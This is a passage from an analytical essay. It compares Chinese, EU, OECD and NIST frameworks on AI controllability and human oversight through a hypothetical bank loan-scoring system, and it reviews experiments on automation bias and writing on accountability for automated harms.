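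New guidance for particular sectors may add more detail. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which will adapt the framework to that sector and direct operators to specific practices. Power stations and waterworks already have procedures for shutting down machinery, so the profile would be a natural place to explain how people should stop an AI system safely.

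NIST is also working on how organisations should respond after something goes wrong. It held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and published a report on the results in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers cyber-attacks on these systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, which could help with a problem the framework leaves open. If an airport rents its baggage software from a supplier who runs it remotely, MANAGE 2.4 requires somebody to be responsible for switching it off, but the airport and the supplier may each assume the other is responsible.

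The "SI" in the workshop's title stands for "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with this one. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that federal agencies must use the new term in websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, as far as the law permits. For now, it covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. Agencies don't have to rewrite older documents, so version 1.0 of the framework can keep its name.

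NIST has adopted the change. In November 2026, for example, it announced a draft "Super Intelligence (SI)" report on attacks against machine learning (NIST, 2026). Other agencies have been less consistent. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some still write "AI".

The new term makes international comparisons harder. "Superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, which is often what people who worry about losing control of AI have in mind, but an "SI system" in a current NIST document may be a spam filter. Readers might therefore mistake an American recommendation on how to shut down SI systems for a response to TC260's warnings about AI that seizes control from humans, when it concerns ordinary software.

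## Would the frameworks ask different things of the same system?

Suppose a bank buys an AI system that scores 10,000 personal loan applications a day, and two reviewers oversee it on eight-hour shifts. If they checked every application and never took a break, they could spend 5.76 seconds on each. If the system flagged 500 doubtful cases and decided the other 9,500 by itself, they would have about 115 seconds per flagged case. The bank would need 40 reviewers to give every application that much time.

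Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that the EU AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The table shows what each text would require of them. The Chinese column covers only the six basic requirements of the 2021 norms.

| Demand | China's 2021 norms (voluntary) | EU AI Act (law, applies from December 2027) | OECD principles (voluntary) | NIST framework (voluntary) |
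|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | People may terminate it at any time | Law: a stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | Safe override or decommissioning if the system risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways | Mechanisms for deactivating it if its results don't fit the intended use |
| Overriding one decision | Only a general right of humans to decide for themselves | Law: reviewers can disregard, override or reverse any output | Human oversight, as one example of a safeguard | Monitoring plans that include override |
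| Understanding the output | Not among the basic requirements | Law: reviewers can interpret it correctly | Plain explanations for applicants, where feasible and useful | An explained model, output interpreted in context, and proficient operators |
| The applicant's right to refuse | A right to accept or reject AI services | None in Article 14 | None, but information for challenging the result | None, but a process for appeals |
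| A named responsible person | Humans are ultimately responsible, with clearly defined duties | Law: the bank assigns oversight to competent people with authority (Article 26) | "AI actors" are accountable, but the bank need not name anyone | Documented roles, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk |
| Proof by testing | Not among the basic requirements | Law, but indirect: oversight must be effective, though Article 14 prescribes no test | Records and risk management, but no specific test | Regular safety evaluations and evidence that the system can fail safely |

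Only the EU column contains law, but a Chinese bank may still have legal duties. China's 2026 ethics review measures are binding and could apply when a company develops such a system.

### Specifying control over the loan system

The bank can prove that its system is controllable only if somebody specifies what "controllable" means. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on controllability, offers a starting point. It covers observing a system's state, changing that state, transferring control from one controller to another, the cost of that transfer, and verification.

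A state is a stage or phase of a system's operation. ISO/IEC recommend that every state should mean something to the business, last long enough for testing, be visible to qualified people through logs or similar tools, and be reachable through a defined set of operations. The bank might define four states:

- automatic: the system decides most applications and sends the doubtful ones to the reviewers
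- review only: the system scores applications, but a person releases every decision
- paused: the system accepts applications but decides none
- out of control: the system can't receive or carry out commands

A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe. If the reviewers' screen froze and nobody knew whether the system was still refusing applicants, the bank would have to treat that state as unsafe, even if every decision later turned out to be correct. The bank would also need to design the pause carefully. If the system refused every application that arrived during a pause, the bank would lose no money on bad loans, but the applicants would not consider that safe.

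A controller changes the system's state through a "control point", a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a physical switch or a software function. The loan system might have a pause command, a setting for the minimum score, and a release button for each decision. The control points available to someone for a particular purpose are their "span of control". If the reviewers have only the release buttons and the head of credit has the pause command, the reviewers can correct single decisions but can't stop the system.

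ISO/IEC distinguish taking control of a system from using that control. When one reviewer hands the pause command to a colleague at the end of a shift, control has passed to the colleague, even if neither of them ever pauses the system. This distinction helps the bank find times when nobody has control. If both reviewers work from nine to five and applications arrive evenly around the clock, nobody controls the pause command for sixteen hours a day, during which the system handles about 6,700 applications. A program could take control of the command at night, but that alone wouldn't satisfy Article 14.

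The "cost of control" includes time, energy and other resources, as well as effects outside the system. The bank receives about 417 applications an hour, so a one-hour pause leaves 417 people waiting. If reviewers decided those cases by hand, at 115 seconds each, they would need more than 13 hours. A manager who knows this may hesitate to pause the system on suspicion alone. The bank could reduce the delay by keeping an older scoring program ready, which would make people more willing to use the pause command.

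Delay also matters, because the system keeps deciding applications until it stops. If it stops ten seconds after the command, it will probably decide one or two more. If a reviewer first has to spend ten minutes looking for an authorised manager, it will decide about 70. An engineer who tests only the command will miss most of that delay.

### Testing control, and testing oversight

The ISO/IEC specification has separate clauses on verification and validation, and includes examples of how to document both. Verification means checking whether engineers built what the system's specification describes, and validation means checking whether the result meets the need in practice.

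To verify the loan system, an engineer could send the pause command repeatedly during the busiest hour and record whether any refusals still go out. Validation might include an unannounced drill in which a supervisor tells the reviewers that the scores are wrong and times how long they take to pause the system. The bank would have to choose its own pass mark, because TS 8200 is meant for every kind of organisation and its introduction refers only to "reasonable" limits on time, space, energy and complexity.

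TS 8200 also has separate requirements for systems that keep learning while in use. These matter if the loan system adjusts itself every night based on which customers have repaid. The pause command would probably still work after an update, but an earlier explanation of the scores might no longer be correct.

The wording of ISO/IEC TS 8200 became slightly weaker between the original proposal and the published version. The proposal states that the effectiveness of control transfer "needs to be tested", while the introduction to the published version says only that the effectiveness of control "can be tested". The proposal also states that a transfer "should be easily executable", while the published version says that it "ideally" stays within reasonable limits. These changes might only reflect drafting conventions, as the published version has a separate clause for requirements.

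So controllability can be specified and tested, but the loan system could pass all of an engineer's tests even if its reviewers had only 5.76 seconds per application.

Testing human oversight is harder. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found little research on how to score human agency and oversight. It proposed its own criteria, including whether a human has had enough training and whether the system can stop. The bank could check both quickly and still not know whether its reviewers make good decisions.

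Langer and colleagues describe possible tests ranging from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that somebody has told the reviewers about automation bias. In an experiment, reviewers would oversee the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected bad outputs. Langer and colleagues warn that checklists can lead people to assume wrongly that a system complies, while experiments cost a lot and their findings may not apply to other settings. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough.

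That is sensible advice for the bank, but a checklist could give a clear answer that is wrong. The bank would pass because it has a button, has trained its reviewers and has assigned them their roles. The auditor would also have to record how many seconds each reviewer has per case.

The car industry grades the machine and the person together. Shinde and colleagues explain that driver-based controllability in ISO 26262 has four classes, C0 to C3, and assumes the driver is paying attention. A similar grade for loan software would be useful because it would get worse as the reviewers' workload grew. But someone would first have to measure how fast and how well reviewers react, which is the expensive part of testing oversight.

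### Who led TS 8200, and who relies on it

Chinese experts led the work on TS 8200. The 2025 *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* by SESEC, Europe's standardisation expert in China, lists it among six published international standards whose development members of China's national AI standards subcommittee led. SESEC's earlier *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* lists it as ongoing work of a Chinese group headed by the country's electronics standards institute, with deputies from Tsinghua University and the telecoms company ZTE.

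This fits the prominence of *kekong* in Chinese policy, but TS 8200 is not a statement of Chinese policy. An international subcommittee prepared it, and it contains nothing about the state or the Communist Party. According to AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*, a Western standards body, Canada's CSA, has adopted it.

None of the four frameworks relies on TS 8200. The Chinese norms and NIST's framework predate it, and neither Article 14 nor the OECD principles refer to it. NIST lists comparisons between its framework and several other ISO/IEC standards, including those on AI risk management and impact assessment, but none with TS 8200.

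The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the planned European standards, including human oversight but not controllability. If the EU officially cites one of these standards, an annex will match its clauses to legal requirements. DIN's draft on human oversight already has such an annex. The supplier of the loan system could use TS 8200 to design a good pause command, but doing so wouldn't give the system the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a cited European standard.

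TS 8200, a Chinese-led specification of controllability, may have more influence through international guidance on human oversight that builds on it. According to its scope, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which was still a draft in November 2025, "extends ISO/IEC TS 8200".

### The case that only the words differ

This connection supports the view that controllability and human oversight are much the same requirement. The ISO/IEC draft defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems".

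An older ISO/IEC report on ethical concerns about AI uses the words the other way round. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a study in French, explains that the purpose of "human control of technology" in the report is to keep important decisions subject to human review. This control can involve having a qualified person authorise automated decisions, and critically assessing when to delegate decisions to AI at all. EU drafters would call the first human oversight. In the bank, either term would mean that a trained employee approves important loan decisions.

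ISO/IEC's standards use the word "control" no more consistently than NIST's framework does. TS 8200 explains that ISO/IEC's guidance on AI risk management uses the word to mean an organisation's ability to limit risky activities.

The first row of the table is the best evidence for this view. A pause command that works at any time, leaves applications safely on hold and has somebody in charge of it would largely satisfy all four texts, whether the requirement came from Beijing, Brussels, Paris or Washington. I therefore expect the choice of heading to make almost no difference to the stop function itself.

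### Where the bank would have to act differently

The Chinese norms include a right "to accept or reject AI-provided services", but they don't make clear whether the bank must offer an alternative to applicants who refuse. On a generous reading, it must offer a human assessment to anyone who doesn't want the system to score them. If 2% of applicants chose this and each assessment took twenty minutes, the bank would need about 67 more hours of work a day, or more than eight extra reviewers. On a narrow reading, applicants who refuse are free to go to another bank, and this one loses only their business.

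Under NIST's framework, people can "appeal system outcomes", but only after a decision. If the bank refused 3,000 applications a day and 2% of those applicants appealed, the appeals would take 20 hours a day at the same twenty minutes each. The OECD principles would give refused applicants information for a challenge. Article 14 gives them nothing, but the EU's data protection rule on fully automated decisions could matter a great deal for the 9,500 applications that no reviewer reads.

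The texts also differ on when somebody may stop the system, so the bank could have very different rules for using the same stop button. Suppose the system predicts defaults accurately but refuses nearly everyone in a town where the main employer has just closed. It is doing what the bank bought it to do, so NIST's provision on deactivation wouldn't clearly apply. Under the OECD's clause, the bank would have to decide whether the harm was "undue". The Chinese norms let people terminate a system "at any time", and the stop procedure in the European Commission's text of Article 14 doesn't depend on a fault either.

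The frameworks also differ on testing. A bank that follows NIST's framework should collect evidence that its safeguards work. The Chinese right to terminate a system at any time is stricter in one way, since a stop command that fails once in a hundred attempts doesn't satisfy it. But a bank that hasn't tested the command may not discover the fault until it tries to stop the system and can't.

Someone who predicted the bank's duties from the headings alone would get these differences wrong. The Chinese clause on controllability gives the applicant the broadest right, while the EU article on human oversight has the most detailed requirement for the stop mechanism.

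The wording matters most for the two reviewers. The Chinese norms require AI to be "always under human control". If this means that people can always intervene, the bank complies as long as the pause command works and somebody can reach it, even though no one reads 95% of the applications. If it means that people actually supervise the decisions, two reviewers are far too few. Article 14 is clearer that people must be able to oversee the system effectively, but none of the four texts sets a minimum time per case, so a bank could give its reviewers 5.76 seconds per application without breaking a numerical limit.

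## Does a human overseer have control in practice?

Overseers who can override an AI system often fail to use that power well, even with far more time than the bank's reviewers might have. In experiments, people accept a good deal of bad advice from AI and sometimes reject good advice. Some designs help, but most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, so it is harder to tell how much control overseers have at work.

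In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) criticised human oversight as a form of protection while the EU AI Act was still a proposal. Green reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills, and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. The vast majority of that research suggested that people couldn't reliably do what the policies expected of them. Green concluded that the policies gave governments a false sense of security and helped them justify using faulty algorithms.

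Since then, researchers have run larger experiments, tested advice from language models, and tried some remedies. Their results mostly support Green's doubts about overseers, but also show that people can trust AI too little and that better design can improve their decisions.

### Why people don't use an override

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to.

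Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

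People are also more likely to defer to AI when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also reports that having the system explain itself doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Overseers may also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might have influenced the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later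 trial, still describes the evidence on this question as scarce.

### Overseers and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory AI advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay.

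The researchers trained AI models on the results. The "generic" models used each applicant's gender and nationality, as well as age, education, income and interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one.

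The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. A participant could see, for example, that a man had gained points for being male while a woman had lost points for being female.

Participants were nevertheless just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias.

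However, the participants often did not follow the algorithm's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust advice from algorithms, rather than the automation bias one might have expected. This aversion is compatible with the finding of a small push towards men, which is hard to notice in one person's 12 choices but adds up over the 5,724 choices made by the group with the generic model.

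Financial incentives may have influenced participants' decisions. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one. Rejecting its advice on principle could therefore cost them money. This made the experiment a harsh test of people's willingness to correct discrimination, but a fairly realistic one, since employers also reward results.

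The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards and found a similar pressure to agree. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

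American participants followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Each participant did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations.

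The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates. The high-status jobs included nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and the low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
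| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants' opinions of the AI gave them little protection from its influence. Some people described its recommendations as poor, but their choices for high-status jobs still shifted strongly towards non-White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

These figures probably exaggerate how easily a recruiter would follow a biased AI. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. The bias was also hard to recognise. A system choosing two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six, and each participant saw such a one-sided recommendation only once. The experiment is better evidence that individual overseers can't see a pattern of discrimination than that they don't care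 about it.

### Overseers and factual errors

Unlike many hiring decisions, which have no single right answer, a diagnosis can be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

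Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed recommendations also reduced the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These doctors were competent, had specific training and were free to ignore the AI, as Article 26 of the AI Act requires of overseers. The trial had no untrained group, so training may still have helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals which suggests that it is, since wrong recommendations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

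Professional experience may not prepare people to oversee AI. Johannes Walter, a researcher interviewed in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, points out that judges have a great deal of legal training, but there isn't much research on how to improve their judgement of AI advice.

The effort of correcting an AI also affects how people check its work, even in a simple clerical task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures each that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one. Those who had to enter corrections let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so the two groups' overall accuracy hardly differed.

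A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but the type of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions.

The participants spent about 48 seconds on each of the last seven figures. The bank's reviewers would have 115 seconds per flagged case, which might be enough to notice a mistyped income but not to work out that the system has misunderstood how a self-employed applicant earns money.

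### What the AI Act does about automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, but argue that it deals with the bias badly. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but doesn't explicitly require anyone to reduce it. A provider might therefore think that a warning in the manual is enough. The Pakistani trial suggests that it wouldn't be, since 20 hours of training didn't protect the doctors from the bias.

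The Act also gives only the provider an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although the deployer controls some of its causes. A confusing screen, tiredness, a heavy workload and poor training can all contribute to the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working environment. The bank's software supplier, for example, could make warnings easier to see but couldn't hire a third reviewer. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly read the deployer's duty to provide training and support as covering it.

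A violation would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision isn't proof of automation bias, because careful people make mistakes too. An investigator would need to examine many decisions or run an expensive experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps of an overseer's decisions. Two hundred consecutive approvals at three seconds each, for example, would look suspicious.

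Sometimes nobody can be sure what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview, the rate for women is only 75% of the rate for men. An overseer might still judge the selection fair after reading the applications. An investigator couldn't easily tell whether that overseer had used good judgement or had just accepted the system's selection.

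The Act also contains a loophole that lets providers decide for themselves that some systems on its high-risk list don't pose a significant risk, for instance because the software isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 wouldn't apply to that software, even though automation bias could give it much more influence in practice than its provider intended.

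Another criticism is that the Act mentions only automation bias. Providers might encourage overseers to reject too many recommendations, which could also harm people. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study would have needed help to trust good advice as well as to reject discriminatory advice. Laux and Ruschemeier recognise that the legislators may have deliberately preferred human mistakes to decisions that machines make in practice.

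EU data protection law is stricter in that an automated score can count as an automated decision even if a person has the power to decide otherwise. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice made this depend on whether the score was decisive in the final decision on a loan. If it was, the bank couldn't avoid the law just by having a reviewer click "approve". Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's rules on overseers and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

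### Which designs help?

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if awareness of automation bias isn't enough, this requirement obliges companies to take measures that work. They want the European standards to refer to the latest research on how people interact with AI. A later draft of the oversight standard, from the German institute DIN, does at least cover testing for automation bias. On this reading, the experiments show problems that companies must fix, without showing that compliance is impossible.

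A follow-up to the Pakistani trial gives this reply some support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two nudges on 72 AI-trained doctors. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, but the researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of its recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

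Doctors who saw the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, though the real benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The prompts also depend on three other AI models. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green, and the doctor would have even less reason to check. The method is promising for errors that other models can recognise, but it does much less to keep human judgement independent.

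The evidence for other remedies is mixed:

- **Make rejection easy.** The emissions experiment suggests that people catch more errors if they can flag a figure without having to supply the right one. They also flag more correct figures, so somebody has to sort these out later.
- **Choose sceptical reviewers.** They caught more of the AI's errors in the same experiment, but they were also more likely to reject correct figures.
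- **Test people for bias beforehand.** In the résumé experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations before the task seemed to shift some choices by about 13%. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

In two studies of ways to help human judges, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it was hard to help people who already had an answer from a mostly reliable AI. Overseers stay alert when a system is wrong half the time, but they get very little practice at rejecting answers from one that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

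Human oversight may work better in real workplaces than the experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot. But the trial had no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research has only begun to explore how people oversee AI in real settings.

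### Oversight by an institution

Another reply is that one person at a screen shouldn't have to provide all the oversight. Green proposed in 2021 that a government agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. This would restore much of what the EU's expert group meant by a human in command. It would also have forced Ofqual to defend its grading algorithm before any pupil received a grade.

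*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight for systems already in use. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, developers and others look for problems across many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts.

The systemic layer could catch discrimination that individual reviewers would miss. Suppose one in 200 of the bank's applicants lives in the town where the main employer has closed. The system would handle 50 applications from the town a day, but if it flagged cases at the same rate everywhere, only two or three of these would reach the reviewers. Neither reviewer would be likely to notice that the system was refusing nearly everyone in the town. An analyst with a week's results would have 350 applications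 from the town and could see the pattern on a map.

By then, the bank would have refused most of those 350 people. Systemic oversight mainly protects later applicants, so the bank would also need a way to reopen earlier decisions. The analyst might feel the same loyalty to the employer as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study. That is a reason for Green's public review, which gives some power to people outside the institution.

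Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend moving from reliance on individuals to an integrated system, in which organisations monitor both the results and the overseers' decisions to override. This fits their finding that participants brought their own biases. But neither they nor Gaube and colleagues tested such a system against individual oversight, so the proposal, though reasonable, has little direct evidence behind it.

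### Would a reliable stop function be enough?

Controllability also depends on the overseer. A stop command works equally well whether the person in charge is a sceptic or an enthusiast, but that person still has to use it. The stop function gives them the power to intervene, but Gaube and colleagues point out that intervention also requires the understanding to recognise when to act.

Errors of omission are therefore a particular danger. If the bank's system starts misreading incomes but displays no warning, the reviewers may assume it is working properly and not use the pause command. The system would then keep issuing refusals, even though it is fully controllable.

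False alarms make the decision harder. Suppose the system has a serious fault on one day in a thousand. The head of credit recognises 90% of the faulty days, but also suspects a fault on 1% of the normal ones. Over a thousand days, she would pause the system about eleven times, and about ten of those would be unnecessary. She might reasonably start looking for more evidence before acting, and a real fault would then last longer.

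An automatic cut-off could act without her, for example by pausing the system whenever it refused more than 40% of applicants in an hour. This would work well for faults the bank had anticipated. But it would miss a fault that made the system refuse more women and correspondingly fewer men, because the overall refusal rate would stay the same. Somebody also has to choose the limit and decide when it is safe to restart the system.

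A stop function is most useful when anyone can see that something has gone wrong, for instance when a delivery robot is heading for a motorway. The participants in the résumé experiment could ignore the AI whenever they liked, but no one saw enough decisions to realise that anything was wrong.

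## Can accountability replace control?

If overseers often fail to use the controls they have, a legislator might worry less about control and make somebody answer for the damage. The Chinese norm that humans are ultimately responsible and NIST's "accountable and transparent" characteristic both suggest this approach, because neither depends on anyone being able to stop the system. Whether it works depends on what answering for a system involves. Blaming people for an accident they couldn't have prevented is unfair, but making a company pay for it may be reasonable.

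### Blame without control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. On this view, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible while it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns a house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

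Machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted the delay. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it improves, and a better programmer would not have removed them. Matthias calls this a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm but nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

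The gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. The manufacturer couldn't predict this particular delay, but it could predict that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting. It could have set a maximum wait of five minutes that the software couldn't change. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he doesn't think statistics solve the problem, because knowing that 97% of lifts run well doesn't rule out an error in one of them. That is true, but people often blame someone for taking a known risk even if she couldn't know whom it would hurt. A gap remains where nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, or where everyone took reasonable precautions.

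In practice, when responsibility for a failure is unclear, people tend to blame the person closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the expense of a human operator who had only limited control over the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in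 a front-page headline. The control room's designers, and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter, attracted much less attention.

Pilots face a similar problem. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software does most of the flying. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot suddenly disconnected, leaving the flying to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

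In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software did not recognise her as a person, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Yet within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

None of these operators was simply a scapegoat. The staff at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps, and the Uber driver may have been watching a television programme. Operators don't always take the blame, either. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that by then, months of investigation had identified the software error, which the technicians had had no way of seeing.

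An overseer of an AI system is much easier to blame than those technicians, because the overseer has formal power to intervene. If the bank's two reviewers let a bad refusal through, their employer can truthfully point out that they could have overridden it, and may not mention that they had only 5.76 seconds to do so. Holding them accountable would then do little to improve the next decision, because the people who could hire a third reviewer would have escaped the blame.

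### Meaningful human control

One proposed solution is to ensure that the person who answers for a system has the right kind of control over it. Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, but without a detailed account of what it requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

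Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. A system can get good results without doing this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. The bank's system could make the same kind of mistake. The bank wants to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, but the system might learn to refuse everyone from a particular town. Even if it were right about most of them, it would be tracking their address and not their ability to repay.

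Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who helped to design or use it. This person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink.

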